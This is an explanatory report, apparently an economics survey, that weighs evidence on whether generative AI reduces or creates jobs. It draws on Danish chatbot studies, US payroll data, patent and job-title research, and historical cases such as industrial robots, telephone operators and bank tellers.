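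The result for early-career workers bears most directly on the first position. Their employment has fallen in several exposed Danish occupations, including software development, customer support, law and marketing, much as in the United States. But it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard calculated how much of the decline AI adoption could explain if every encouraging workplace had seen the largest fall their estimates allow:

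$$0.43 \times 0.33 \approx 0.14 \text{ percentage points}$$

Early-career workers made up about 8% of employment, and their share fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. AI adoption could account for at most about a quarter of that fall. The rest must have other causes, such as the wider economy or hiring freezes by managers who expected AI to improve.

Humlum and Vestergaard's study compares workplaces that adopted AI with those that did not, so it would miss a decline that was the same in both. This could happen if managers everywhere hired fewer juniors because of what they had read about AI. AI could also have affected non-adopters through competition. Humlum and Vestergaard reply that the 11 occupations kept a stable share of about 20% of all hours and earnings in Denmark, and that 99.5% of non-users said AI had not affected their earnings. This is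 reasonable evidence against a large effect on these occupations as a whole, but weaker evidence about beginners, since a survey of workers would not include people who were never hired.

The difference in chatbot use between workplaces is also smaller than it sounds. About 41% of workers had tried chatbots at work even where the employer did nothing to promote them, compared with 76% where the employer encouraged use but offered neither training nor its own chatbot. Only 7% of the first group and 18% of the second used them daily. The estimates therefore compare workplaces where more people use AI with workplaces where fewer do.

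American evidence on firms is less reassuring. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum (2025) found that hiring of junior workers slowed at firms that adopted AI. They identified adopters by job advertisements that asked for AI skills, and Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that such advertisements capture everyday use of chatbots. The Danish survey measures adoption more directly, but it covers a smaller economy and ends in 2024.

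### What the null results rule out

How reassuring these findings are depends on how large an effect AI could have had. Meng and Chen considered a hypothetical case they call full conversion, in which employers turn all the hours saved by AI into job cuts. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed Americans aged 18 to 64 spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI and reported saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. For 1,000 people working 40 hours a week, that is 560 to 880 hours a week, or 14 to 22 full-time jobs.

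Even if firms had turned all the time saved into job cuts, employment would have fallen by only about 2%, which is easy to miss when employment grew by several percent over the same years. In practice, firms use much of that time in other ways. In Denmark, 85% of chatbot users said they had put time saved into other tasks, some of them new.

A small total loss could still be a heavy one for a single group. Suppose early-career workers held 80 of the 1,000 jobs, about the same share as in the Danish study, and all 14 to 22 lost jobs were theirs. Their employment would fall by roughly 18% to 28%. That range includes the 19% gap in the ADP data, so the two positions are compatible, at least arithmetically.

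The Danish results can test this extreme case. Chatbot use was about 35 percentage points higher at workplaces that encouraged it, and users saved about 3% of their hours, so these workplaces saved about 1% more of their total hours than others. The study rules out only a fall of more than 2% in total hours, so all the saved time could still have been cut if the cuts were spread across all workers. But if the encouraging workplaces had taken all the savings from early-career jobs, young workers' share would have fallen by nearly a percentage point, and the estimates rule out a fall of more than a third of a point. Meng and Chen calculate that losses confined to young workers could account for at most 34% to 36% of the time saved. This assumes that the extra users at encouraging workplaces saved as much time as the average user.

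For the United States, Meng and Chen re-estimated the Budget Lab's comparison using the Current Population Survey. They assumed that employment in an occupation responds to the share of its working time that people spend using AI:

$$\Delta \log L_o = -q\,h_o$$

Here $L_o$ is employment in occupation $o$, $h_o$ is the share of working time spent using AI, and $q$ is how strongly employment responds to AI use. At the dates of this comparison, workers saved about 0.36 hours for every hour they used AI, so the benchmark for full conversion of saved time into job cuts is a $q$ of 0.36. If the data ruled out values that high, they would show that employers had not turned all the saved time into job cuts.

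The calculation then runs roughly as follows:

1. Between early 2022 and early 2026, employment in the most exposed occupations grew by about 1.3% relative to the comparison group. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 5.0% to a rise of 7.6%.
2. The bound implies that people in the exposed occupations spent about 12.8 percentage points more of their working time using AI than people in the comparison group.
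3. The largest response that fits the data is therefore 5.0 divided by 12.8, or about 0.39.
4. Full conversion would have produced a relative fall of 0.36 times 12.8, or about 4.6%, which lies just inside the interval.

The null result is too imprecise to rule out full conversion, because 0.39 is higher than 0.36. It doesn't support full conversion either, since the best estimate is a small relative increase in exposed employment.

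The margin is narrow and depends on choices that Meng and Chen made after seeing the relevant results. When they removed the trend from 2015 to 2019, the bound fell to 0.38. An earlier version of that calculation, based on 499 random simulations, excluded full conversion, but it no longer did when they ran almost two million. A similar comparison, following a design by the economist Bharat Chandar, gave a bound of 0.45 against a benchmark of 0.35.

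All these bounds rest on the strong assumptions that employment responds to AI time in the same way in every occupation, that no other trend affects exposed occupations differently, and that the people in the time-use surveys resemble those in the employment data. Displaced workers who move into less exposed occupations would inflate the measured gap, as they could in the ADP data.

The most doubtful assumption is that AI time rises in proportion to observed exposure. When Meng and Chen compared 22 broad occupation groups, time spent using AI rose only about 23% as steeply as this assumption requires, though the estimate is uncertain and may not hold for individual occupations. If it did hold for them, the difference in AI time would be about 3 points instead of 12.8, and full conversion would widen the employment gap by only about 1%. A confidence interval that extends to a 5% fall is far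 too wide to detect an effect that small. The Budget Lab comparison could exclude full conversion only if AI time rose at least 10% more steeply than in proportion to exposure.

Workers' reports also miss some automation. If a company installs software that answers customers without an employee, nobody reports those hours as time spent using AI. The 2% figure is therefore an upper limit only on the time workers themselves save, and losses from fully automated work would be additional.

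Meng and Chen want employment trackers to publish AI hours by occupation, show how those hours vary with exposure, and give the weights behind their employment comparisons. The time-use and employment figures would need to cover the same workers. More precise employment data would also help. In a separate analysis of 686 occupations between May 2022 and May 2025, Meng and Chen found that the statistical error would have to shrink by 51% to 64% before the same estimate could rule out full conversion.

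## The case that AI creates new work

People who expect AI to create work usually accept that it also removes some, but they expect rising demand and new tasks to make up for the loss. Both have created work many times before. It is less certain that they will do so with AI soon enough to help the people whose work it removes.

### Cheaper output and new tasks

The economist James Bessen is known for arguing that automation can add jobs by making output cheaper. In the nineteenth century, power looms took over nearly all the labour of weaving a yard of cotton cloth, yet the number of American weavers grew. Most people owned few clothes, and they bought far more cloth as the price fell. Weaving jobs declined only later, once people had most of the cloth they wanted and further price cuts brought few extra sales. In the terms of the tax-return example, the price elasticity of demand started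 well above 1 and later dropped below it.

Bessen's account implies that AI should raise employment where people want much more of a product than they can now afford. Custom software might qualify, since many small firms cannot pay for it today. Payroll processing probably doesn't, because a firm needs only one payroll however cheap it gets.

Work can also grow through new tasks. David Autor, an economist at MIT, has done much of the research on these. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) argue that machines can lower the demand for labour by doing work more cheaply than people, even if the amount of work has no limit. Autor therefore does not rely on the old reply that work can never run out. The British economist David Schloss mocked the opposite belief, that there is a fixed amount of work to do, as the "theory of the Lump of Labour" in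 1891. Autor and his colleagues think new work offsets this fall in demand because it calls for expertise that few people have yet, and employers have to pay for it.

### Job titles that did not exist in 1940

*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) measures new work with an index that US Census Bureau staff use to classify the jobs people write on their forms. When staff keep meeting a job title that fits no entry, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. They added "airplane designer" to the 1950 edition, "mental-health counselor" in 1970, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "sommelier" in 2010. The researchers compared successive editions and excluded changes of wording. For example, they did not count "software applications developer" as new because the index already had "software developer".

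"New Frontiers: The Origins and Content of New Work, 1940–2018" estimates that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked under job titles added to the Census Bureau's list since 1940. The share was 74% for professionals and 46% for production workers. The Census Bureau does not publish how many people hold each title, so these estimates are based on the share of each occupation's titles that are new. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, the method counts 5% of its workers as doing new work, however many people actually hold those titles.

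For their 2026 study, Autor and colleagues could read individual respondents' written descriptions of their jobs, and found that 18.3% of US workers between 2011 and 2023 had jobs introduced since 1970. The older method would have put the share at about one in three. The direct count is cautious because it treats doubtful matches as old work, but the 60% figure is probably too high.

Neither figure measures jobs gained. The Census Bureau does not systematically remove obsolete job titles from its index, so the index cannot show how much old work disappeared. Many new titles are also specialised versions of existing jobs. If 100 electricians retrain to install solar panels, 100 people have moved into new work, but total employment has not changed.

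### Innovations that extend labour and innovations that replace it

A better test is whether the technologies that bring new job titles also bring more jobs. Autor and colleagues compared the text of US patents from 1920 to 2018 with each occupation's job titles, which indicate what its workers produce, and with a description of their tasks. They classed a patent as augmenting, meaning that it extends what those workers can offer, if it resembled the titles, and as automating if it resembled the tasks. For example, a 1999 method for strengthening fingernails matched the title of fingernail technician, and a 1976 machine for processing mail matched the tasks of mail handlers. A patent could count as both or neither.

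Occupations with more augmenting patents gained new job titles and employment. Automating patents brought no new titles and reduced employment. Growing occupations might attract more inventors, so the researchers also used breakthroughs from two decades earlier to predict later patents, and estimated the effect of only the predicted patents. By this method, an occupation with 10% more exposure to augmenting patents grew by an extra 0.36% over a decade, while 10% more exposure to automating patents lowered growth by 0.42%. These estimates support the claim that innovation can create work as well as destroy it. Because they compare occupations within an industry, they do not show which effect was larger for the whole economy.

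The same occupations tended to get both kinds of patent, which is another reason not to treat a high AI exposure score as a forecast of job loss.

The balance between jobs added and jobs removed seems to have worsened after 1980. In the simpler regressions, augmenting patents added fewer jobs than before, and automating patents removed more. The estimates based on earlier breakthroughs show the same pattern but are too imprecise to establish a change, and Autor and colleagues consider their measures too new for a firm conclusion.

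Acemoglu and Restrepo reached a similar result without looking at patents or titles. They started from the labour share, the part of an industry's income that goes to its workers. Suppose it falls from 60% to 55% over five years, and changes in wages and the cost of equipment explain one point of the fall. They count the other four points as displacement, a sign that machines have taken over tasks. They count an unexplained rise as new tasks. Across US industries, displacement reduced the demand for labour by about 0.5% a year between 1947 and 1987, and new tasks raised it by about the same amount. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement reduced demand by about 0.7% a year, and new tasks raised it by only half as much.

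This method does not measure tasks directly, so a rise in profit margins could be mistaken for automation. If an industry automates heavily while also adding new tasks, the method captures only the net effect. Still, two quite different kinds of data suggest that new work has fallen behind automation since the 1980s. New work kept pace for forty years after the Second World War, but it does not necessarily do so.

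### Expert work for people with less training

Autor has also argued, in Humlum and Vestergaard's summary, that AI may give workers access to scarce expertise and so help them move into better-paid careers. For instance, a nurse with a good diagnostic tool might make some decisions that now require a doctor. This would create work for people in the middle of the labour market, where earlier computers eliminated many jobs.

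Experiments have found that chatbots help people with less expertise the most. In Denmark, chatbot users changed occupation more often than non-users, and the difference was largest for moves into IT support and clerical work, which do not require formal credentials. Users who switched saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, according to Humlum and Vestergaard. But people often change occupation because they have found better pay, so the comparison probably overstates AI's effect. IT support and clerical work are also among the occupations most exposed to AI, so they may not offer secure careers.

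The claim is also in tension with Autor's own account of why expertise pays. Autor and colleagues argue that expertise must be both necessary and scarce. If AI lets five times as many people do a task well, customers may buy more of it, but the skill is no longer scarce, so its price should fall. There could then be more jobs, but at lower pay than the experts used to earn. In medicine, patients and nurses might be better off and doctors worse off.

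The experiments are also hard to reconcile with the fall in young people's hiring. If AI raises beginners' output the most, firms should want more beginners, unless it also lets senior colleagues do without them, as in the example of the two analysts.

### What has appeared so far

Humlum and Vestergaard found that some Danish workers have already taken on new tasks because of AI. Where employers had no AI initiatives, 8% of chatbot users reported entirely new tasks, compared with about 17% where employers promoted the technology. Only about 41% of workers at workplaces without initiatives had ever used a chatbot at work, so the 8% amounts to roughly 3% of all workers there.

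About 42% of the new AI-related tasks involved producing content, such as drafting product descriptions with a chatbot. Roughly a third involved checking AI output or compliance with rules, and about a quarter involved fitting AI into the workplace, such as writing a law firm's policy on its use. Many teachers said they now had to detect homework written by AI. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot said AI had added to their workload, mostly because they had to monitor and respond to students' use of it.

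These are tasks within existing jobs, and since the earnings and hours of the people doing them had not changed, the tasks may just fill time that AI freed. Some are unlikely to last, because firms need fewer people to work on introducing a system once it is running. Detecting AI-written homework takes up teachers' time without helping students learn more. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, new tasks raise the demand for labour, but it isn't clear that many of these do.

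A broader survey found similar results. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, analysed 2024 interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries. Of these workers, 34% said technology had created new tasks for them and 24% said it had removed tasks. But those questions covered all technology, and only 12% of the workers used generative AI. AI users were 10 percentage points more likely than similar non-users to report new tasks, and 13 points more likely to report lost ones.

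AI may have changed these workers' jobs, or people whose jobs were changing may have taken up AI sooner. To separate the two, Henseke grouped computer users by country and broad occupation. He then predicted each group's AI use from its occupation's exposure to AI and from how common AI was in the rest of the country. Using these predictions, he detected no effect of AI use on the tasks created or removed.

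That null result is weak evidence about new tasks. His best estimate is that going from no AI users to all AI users would raise the share of workers with new tasks by 10 points, the same as the gap between individual users and non-users, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 22 points to a rise of about 42. The result for removed tasks is more informative, because its interval excludes an increase of 13 points or more. So AI users' reports of lost tasks probably had more to do with the kinds of jobs they were in than with AI, at least in 2024.

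New businesses are another possible source of work. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, cite research that found 10% to 20% more businesses being formed in industries where AI can help founders start them. Those figures come from applications and registrations, and a founder who can do everything with AI may never hire anybody. In payroll data to early 2026, they found no link between an industry's exposure to AI and the jobs that existing employers added or cut, or those that new employers created. They note that their theory predicts this result at this stage, but that the result would be the same if AI had no effect.

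The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, the source of the most widely quoted forecasts, projects 170 million new jobs worldwide and 92 million lost ones between 2025 and 2030, a net gain of 78 million. The Forum asked more than 1,000 employers, with about 14 million workers in total, which roles they expected to grow or shrink. It then scaled up their answers using international employment statistics.

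These totals are employers' expectations, and they cover every major trend, including ageing populations and the move to cleaner energy. AI and information processing alone are projected to create 11 million jobs and eliminate 9 million. The net gain of 2 million is under 0.2% of the roughly 1.2 billion jobs covered, and far smaller than the likely error in managers' five-year forecasts. The survey also can't include firms that don't exist yet, so it may miss some of the jobs AI creates.

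### Whether new work arrives in time

A technology can create as many jobs as it destroys and still do great harm if the new jobs come ten years later. Esposito and Zhang, who both work at micro1, a company that recruits people to train AI models, looked for such a delay in the spread of computers. Between 1982 and 1998, firms in their first year added an average of 2.78 million US jobs a year, while existing firms lost a net of nearly a million. Firms in their first year can only add jobs, which explains part of the difference. New firms also appeared across the economy, so computers may not have caused much of this job growth.

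Their comparison of industries is more informative. By 1982, older firms in industries one standard deviation more exposed to automation had lost jobs equal to about 5% of the industry's 1978 employment, relative to less exposed industries. Newer firms had made up less than one percentage point of that loss. By 1998, the estimated loss was about 9 points and the estimated gain at newer firms was about 6, but the margins of error were larger than both estimates. The early loss is therefore fairly well established, but the 1998 estimates are too imprecise to establish a later recovery.

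Esposito and Zhang also built a model in which the length of the gap depends on how fast firms adopt AI. If an improvement arrives all at once, paid hours drop by 4.6%, because existing products need time to expand and new ones to reach customers. If the same improvement spreads over seven years, as they assume AI improvements have, hours dip by only a quarter of a percent and recover after about seven years. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the mechanism is plausible, and it makes the speed of adoption at least as important as what AI can do.

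Data on new job titles do not establish how long new work took to follow the personal computer. In the data that Esposito and Zhang use, titles added during the 1980s accounted for 3.8% of labour in 1990, and titles added during the 1990s accounted for 11.4% in 2000. This looks like a long delay followed by a surge. But Autor and colleagues point out that the Census Bureau hardly updated its index of titles in 1990, apparently for administrative reasons, so some titles from the 1980s may have entered it ten years late. An earlier count by the economist Jeffrey Lin, which Esposito and Zhang also report, has the opposite pattern, with 8.2% in 1990 and 4.4% in 2000.

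### Who gets the new work, and where

People under 30, people with more education and people in cities are more likely to be in new work, even within the same occupation. Autor and colleagues found that workers with advanced degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely to be in new work than otherwise similar high school graduates. This is mildly encouraging for graduates who cannot find a traditional first job, but less so for a 55-year-old clerk in a small town.

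Between 1940 and 1980, much new work was in factories and offices and paid middling wages. Autor and colleagues found that new work has since shifted towards the professions for people with degrees, and largely towards low-paid personal and health services for people without them. Someone who loses an office job to software may well find a kind of job that did not exist a generation ago but earn less.

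New work also doesn't appear readily where old work is disappearing. When Chinese imports cut demand for what some American occupations produced, fewer new job titles appeared in those occupations. By contrast, more new work appears where demand grows. During the Second World War, the US government paid for large factories in some counties. By 1950, the share of workers in new kinds of jobs was 0.35 percentage points higher in those counties than in similar ones that didn't get a factory, according to Autor and colleagues. There had been no difference in 1940.

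People who lived in those counties before the war, not just newcomers, were more likely to move into new work. The effect is modest next to a national share of 7.2%, and it took a wartime building programme to produce it. But it shows that spending partly determines where new work appears.

### If AI can do the new tasks too

All of this history concerns machines built for particular jobs, such as looms, which could not learn to repair other looms. An AI model that drafts reports may also be able to check them, and checking AI output makes up much of the new work in Denmark. The economist Daniel Susskind has described a future in which machines keep taking over tasks, including new ones, until almost none of a country's income goes to workers.

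Autor and colleagues argue that the record so far does not fit the view that machines only take tasks away, though they take that possibility seriously. The variety of work has grown, whereas in that case people would be crowding into fewer and fewer activities. Workers' share of income has risen in some decades and fallen in others. In the United States, though, it has dropped by about a tenth since the early 2000s, a large fall by historical standards.

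Autor and colleagues find that workers in technology-related titles that entered the index between 2000 and 2018 earn about 9% more than comparable workers in older jobs. Workers in technology-related titles from the 1970s no longer have this advantage. The researchers interpret this as expertise becoming less scarce as more people acquire it, though they cannot rule out other explanations. If AI systems learned new expertise within months of people developing it, workers would have much less time to profit from each new kind of work, and less reason to train for it.

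Even then, there might still be jobs for people, but the cost of using AI would limit what those jobs paid. If AI can produce a report for $5, no employer has reason to pay a person more than $5 for an equally good one. Autor and colleagues note that in the extreme case wages fall to the cost of the machines, which may be less than people can live on. Employment statistics could look healthy while that happened. The limit would not apply to work that customers want a person to do, or that the law reserves for people. How many people that work could support would depend on how much of it others were willing to buy.

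## What earlier automation did to routine jobs

Optimists about AI often cite bank tellers, whose numbers rose after cash machines arrived, while pessimists cite factory towns that lost jobs to robots. Whether automation reduced employment has depended on the country, the decade and what other work local employers needed done. Even where employment did not fall, people whose jobs disappeared often did worse than the workers who came after them.

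### The routine-task hypothesis

For most of the computer age, a machine could do a task only if somebody could write down the rules for it. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, based a theory of employment on this limit. They called a task routine if it follows explicit rules, however much concentration it demands. Adding up columns of figures and welding the same joint all day are both routine. Persuading a doubtful customer is not, because nobody can fully explain how they do it.

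The theory predicts that as computers get cheaper, employers use them in place of people for routine tasks. Computers also make people more productive at solving problems and at complex communication, so employers want more of that work:

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Mental | Bookkeeping, filing: computers replace workers | Diagnosing an illness, managing staff: computers help workers |
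| Manual | Repetitive assembly, sorting: machines replace workers | Cleaning a hotel room, driving in traffic: little direct effect |

In US data from 1960 to 1998, Autor, Levy and Murnane found that greater use of computers went together with less labour in routine tasks, both mental and manual, and more in non-routine mental tasks. By their model, these shifts explain 60% of the growth in relative demand for college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes in tasks within occupations that kept the same name. Counts of jobs by title miss these changes. For example, a secretary who once typed letters all day might later arrange travel and deal with visitors instead.

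Routine jobs were mostly in the middle of the pay scale. Office clerks and machine operators usually earned more than cleaners and waiters but less than managers and engineers. As the share of routine work shrank, the shares of better-paid and worse-paid work grew, which economists call job polarisation. Since 1980, new job titles have also appeared mainly in better-paid and worse-paid work.

The hypothesis concerns the mix of jobs, and it makes no prediction about their total number. US employment grew throughout the period.

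### Industrial robots in the United States and Germany

Robots provide a better test of automation's effect on total employment, because some areas got many and others almost none. By the standard definition, an industrial robot works without an operator and can be reprogrammed for different manual tasks such as welding or packing, which excludes machines such as looms. Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020) covers 722 US commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work, from 1990 to 2007. American firms added about one robot per thousand workers over roughly that period.

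Nobody had counted the robots in each area, so Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated its exposure from its industries. In simplified form:

$$E_r = \sum_j s_{jr}\,a_j$$

Here $s_{jr}$ is the share of area $r$'s workers who were in industry $j$ at the start, and $a_j$ is the number of robots that industry adds per thousand workers. Suppose a fifth of a town's workers make cars, the car industry adds 20 robots per thousand workers, and no other industry adds any. The town's exposure is then 4 robots per thousand workers.

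Simply comparing exposed areas with others could mislead, because an American industry might buy robots when it is already in trouble, for instance to survive foreign competition, and would have cut jobs anyway. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used only the part of US adoption that they could predict from adoption in the same industries in European countries that were ahead in robotics. A French carmaker's purchases reflect what robots can do and shouldn't depend on a slump in Michigan. The method would still fail if a common shock had hit the same industries on both continents. But exposed areas had not been falling behind between 1970 and 1990, and adjusting for Chinese imports and the decline of routine jobs changed the results little.

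One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of an area's population in work by 0.39 percentage points and hourly wages by 0.77%, relative to other areas. About six jobs were lost per robot. About a third of the losses were in manufacturing, and most of the rest were in local businesses such as shops and building firms, whose customers had less to spend.

The national loss should be smaller than the local loss, because people elsewhere gain from cheaper goods and higher profits. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate it at 0.2 percentage points of employment, or about 400,000 jobs, and 0.42% of wages. These estimates rely on a model of trade between areas, and Acemoglu and Restrepo advise treating them with more caution than the local ones.

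The local estimates could also be distorted by a shock to car-making towns unrelated to robots, because the car industry accounts for about two-thirds of the differences in exposure between areas. This is less likely because Acemoglu and Restrepo found similar effects when they estimated robots in other industries separately. With data to 2014, the employment effect was 40% smaller and the wage effect 40% larger. They suggest that some jobs may have come back as wages fell.

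Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, applied the same approach to 402 German areas between 1994 and 2014. Germany uses many more robots per worker than the United States, but they found no effect on total employment:

| Local effect | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Factory jobs per extra robot | about −2 | −1.7 |
| Other jobs per extra robot | about −4 | +2.0 |
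| All jobs per extra robot | about −6 | +0.3 |
| Wages, for one more robot per thousand workers | −0.77% | −0.04% |

The American split between factory and other jobs is a rough calculation from the published breakdown, and Dauth and colleagues put German factory losses at about half the American size. On either estimate, the two countries differed more in jobs outside factories. American areas also lost service jobs, while German areas gained them, mainly at firms that sell services such as IT, cleaning and security to other businesses.

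The German study's estimate of the effect on all jobs is indistinguishable from zero. Even the wider of its two margins of error excludes a loss of more than about four jobs per robot, so a local loss as large as the American one is unlikely. It is less certain that new service jobs fully made up for the lost factory jobs, because the estimated gain in service jobs is itself statistically uncertain. Some of that gain may also be outsourcing. If a car plant hands its cleaning to a contractor, the cleaning job is counted as a service job instead of a manufacturing job, even though the same person may be doing the same work.

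In Germany, the adjustment fell mostly on young people. Factories in exposed areas hired fewer of them, and they started their careers in services instead. Existing factory workers became more likely to stay with their employer, often in new and better-paid tasks, but those who had to leave lost earnings that they did not easily recover. *German Robots* (Woessner, 2017), an earlier version of this research, estimated the loss at about 275,000 factory jobs, or 23% of the decline in German manufacturing employment over the period.

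The US payroll data show a similar pattern for AI, with fewer openings for beginners but no fall in total employment. Dauth and colleagues also found that young people in exposed areas more often chose university over vocational training, and think these young people may have gained in the long run.

### Telephone operators

Robots spread gradually and did many kinds of work, while telephone switching machines did one job and often took it over in a whole city at once. In 1920, operators connected calls by plugging wires into a board, which was among the most common jobs for American women. Over the next twenty years AT&T, the country's main telephone company, installed dial telephones and mechanical switches across more than half of the US network.

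*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compared about 2,800 smaller cities, of which 261 had switched to dial telephone service by 1940. The timing was partly arbitrary. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, but Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, kept its operators until 1939. After a switch, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80%. These jobs had made up about 2% of employment for young, white, American-born women, the group from which AT&T hired. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that, because turnover was high, the change may have closed off a first job for as many as 10% to 15% of women in the largest age groups.

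Yet young women who reached working age after the switch were as likely to have a job as those who reached it before. More of them became typists and secretaries, and others went into lower-paid work such as serving food. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that the extra workers had pushed wages down, though wage data from the time are limited. Most of the extra secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests that employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire.

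The women who were already operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross linked census records to family trees on a genealogy website so that they could follow women whose names changed at marriage, and compared the operators with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods. Ten years later, women who had been operators in cities that switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than those in other cities. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among those still working, a switch raised the chance of having moved to a lower-paying occupation by about 10 points.

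Young women's employment overall showed no lasting harm from the switch, but former operators suffered serious losses, so a study of only one group would have missed part of the effect. The recovery also depended on local conditions. In cities that relied heavily on manufacturing, and in places where the Great Depression had left demand weak, the loss of operator jobs seems to have outweighed the growth of other work for young women.

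### Bank tellers

The best-known counterexample to fears of automation is the cash machine, which was supposed to replace bank tellers but did not reduce their number. *Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015) compared the spread of cash machines in the United States with the number of tellers. Between 1985 and 2002, the number of machines rose from 60,000 to 352,000 and the number of tellers from 500,000 to 527,000, according to econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015).

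Bessen argues that cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. The average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, but the number of urban branches rose by 43%, according to a passage from his article reproduced in Finch Capital's *Innovative technology is displacing workers to new jobs rather than replacing*. This is the same mechanism as in the tax-return example.

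The figures support a weaker claim than people often draw from them. Combining the two changes gives:

$$\frac{13}{20} \times 1.43 \approx 0.93$$

By this calculation, new branches offset most of the fall in tellers per branch, but urban branches as a whole still employed about 7% fewer tellers. The national increase covers slightly different years and must have come partly from elsewhere. It was only 5% in 17 years, much slower than the growth of US employment as a whole. State and federal lawmakers were also relaxing limits on where banks could open branches, which gave banks another reason to expand. Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) describes teller numbers as holding steady and rising slightly, which is a fair summary.

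The growth did not last. As customers moved to online and mobile banking, US banks closed branches, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the number of tellers would fall 15.3% by 2029, according to S&P Global. In northern Europe, branches and staff in retail banking had already dropped by 30% to 50% when Finch Capital commented on Bessen's article. Teller jobs survived the cash machine, which took over part of the work inside the branch but made branches cheaper to run. They began to decline when banking apps gave customers less reason to visit a branch. What the history of tellers suggests about AI in a given industry therefore depends on which of these two technologies AI resembles there.

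### Forecasts and outcomes

In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations. About 47% of American jobs were in occupations with a probability above 70%. This was an estimate of what might become technically possible, with no firm date, though many people read it as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear.

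The economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn replied in 2016 with a paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They used what workers reported about their own tasks, because people with the same job title often do different things. A bookkeeper who spends half the week advising clients is harder to replace than one who only enters figures. They judged about 9% of jobs to be at high risk. Neither figure predicts employment, and AI exposure scores don't either.

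Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compared Frey and Osborne's scores with what happened to 70 occupations between 2019 and 2024:

| Risk in Frey and Osborne's scores | Occupations | Average change in employment | Largest fall | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (70% or more) | 36 | −3% | Telemarketers, −51% | Models, +131% |
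| Moderate (30% to 70%) | 18 | −6% | Production workers' helpers, −45% | Financial advisers, +29% |
| Low (under 30%) | 16 | +8% | Mathematicians, −16% | Prosthodontists (dentists who replace teeth), +55% |

The scores got the broad direction right, since low-risk occupations grew on average and the others shrank. Moderate-risk occupations did worse than high-risk ones only because of one occupation, models. The averages give every occupation equal weight, however few people work in it, and without models the high-risk average falls to −6%, the same as the moderate one. The scores were a poor guide to any particular job. The high-risk group had both the largest fall and the largest rise, and 15 of its 36 occupations did not shrink.

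This test is limited. The 70 occupations come from a list of the jobs where AI was most and least applicable, so they don't represent the whole economy, and the pandemic affected many of them. Five years may also be too short to show the full effect. But if nearly half of American jobs had been close to disappearing in 2013, the high-risk occupations should have shrunk by far more than a few percent.

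Broady and colleagues also looked at a newer score of how applicable AI is to each occupation, which Microsoft researchers had derived from 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot assistant. Between 2019 and 2024, employment grew by 4% in the occupations where AI was most applicable and fell by about 1% in those where it was least applicable. Workplace use of AI was still new for most of that period, so these figures are weak evidence of its eventual effect.

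### Where generative AI departs from the pattern

Frey and Osborne thought three kinds of work would be hard to automate: handling objects in cluttered places, creative work, and work that depends on reading other people. Broady and colleagues argue that AI can now do more of all three. They cite a 2025 study in which several language models averaged 82% on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56% for people. Of the 16 occupations in their comparison that Frey and Osborne had rated low-risk, 12, including editors, political scientists and management analysts, are now among those where AI is most applicable.

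The routine-task hypothesis would have counted most of this work as safe too. Its central assumption was that somebody had to write down the rules for a computer to follow, but a language model learns from examples. Nobody can fully explain how to write a tactful letter, but millions of letters exist for a model to learn from. Tacit knowledge is still harder for a model to acquire. The division between routine and non-routine tasks is therefore a poor guide to which office jobs AI will affect, although it remains a reasonable account of what computers did before.

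When German factories and American telephone exchanges automated, much of the harm fell on people who would otherwise have entered the work. Established workers did badly mainly if they lost their jobs. There is no obvious reason for AI to change this pattern, and the fall in hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI is consistent with it. Automation's effect on total employment has varied with demand elsewhere in the economy, and this should also be true of AI.

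AI may spread at a different pace from earlier automation. Feigenbaum and Gross explain in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* that AT&T took nearly a century to automate call switching because almost everything else the company did depended on its operators. Many office tasks are tied to others in the same way, which should slow the adoption of AI. But mechanical switching needed new equipment in every exchange and paid off only in larger markets, whereas a small firm can start using a chatbot the day it decides to.

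The precedents are least reassuring about where people would find work next. Young women who could no longer become telephone operators became typists and secretaries, and young Germans who could not get factory work went into services or to university. Each time, the machines had left other kinds of work largely untouched. AI can do some of the tasks in clerical work, business services and many graduate professions, so it could threaten the jobs people used to move into at the same time as the jobs they were leaving.

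## Whether AI explains the fall in hiring of young workers

Payroll and government records both show that since late 2022 American firms have hired fewer people in their early twenties for work exposed to AI. The cause is much less certain. ChatGPT was released eight months after the US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates, when technology firms were also reversing their heavy pandemic hiring. Critics of the Stanford payroll study have blamed the fall on these two changes and on remote work, according to Fortune (2026). Other possible causes are a larger supply of graduates and a general slowdown in hiring, which tends to hit newcomers hardest.

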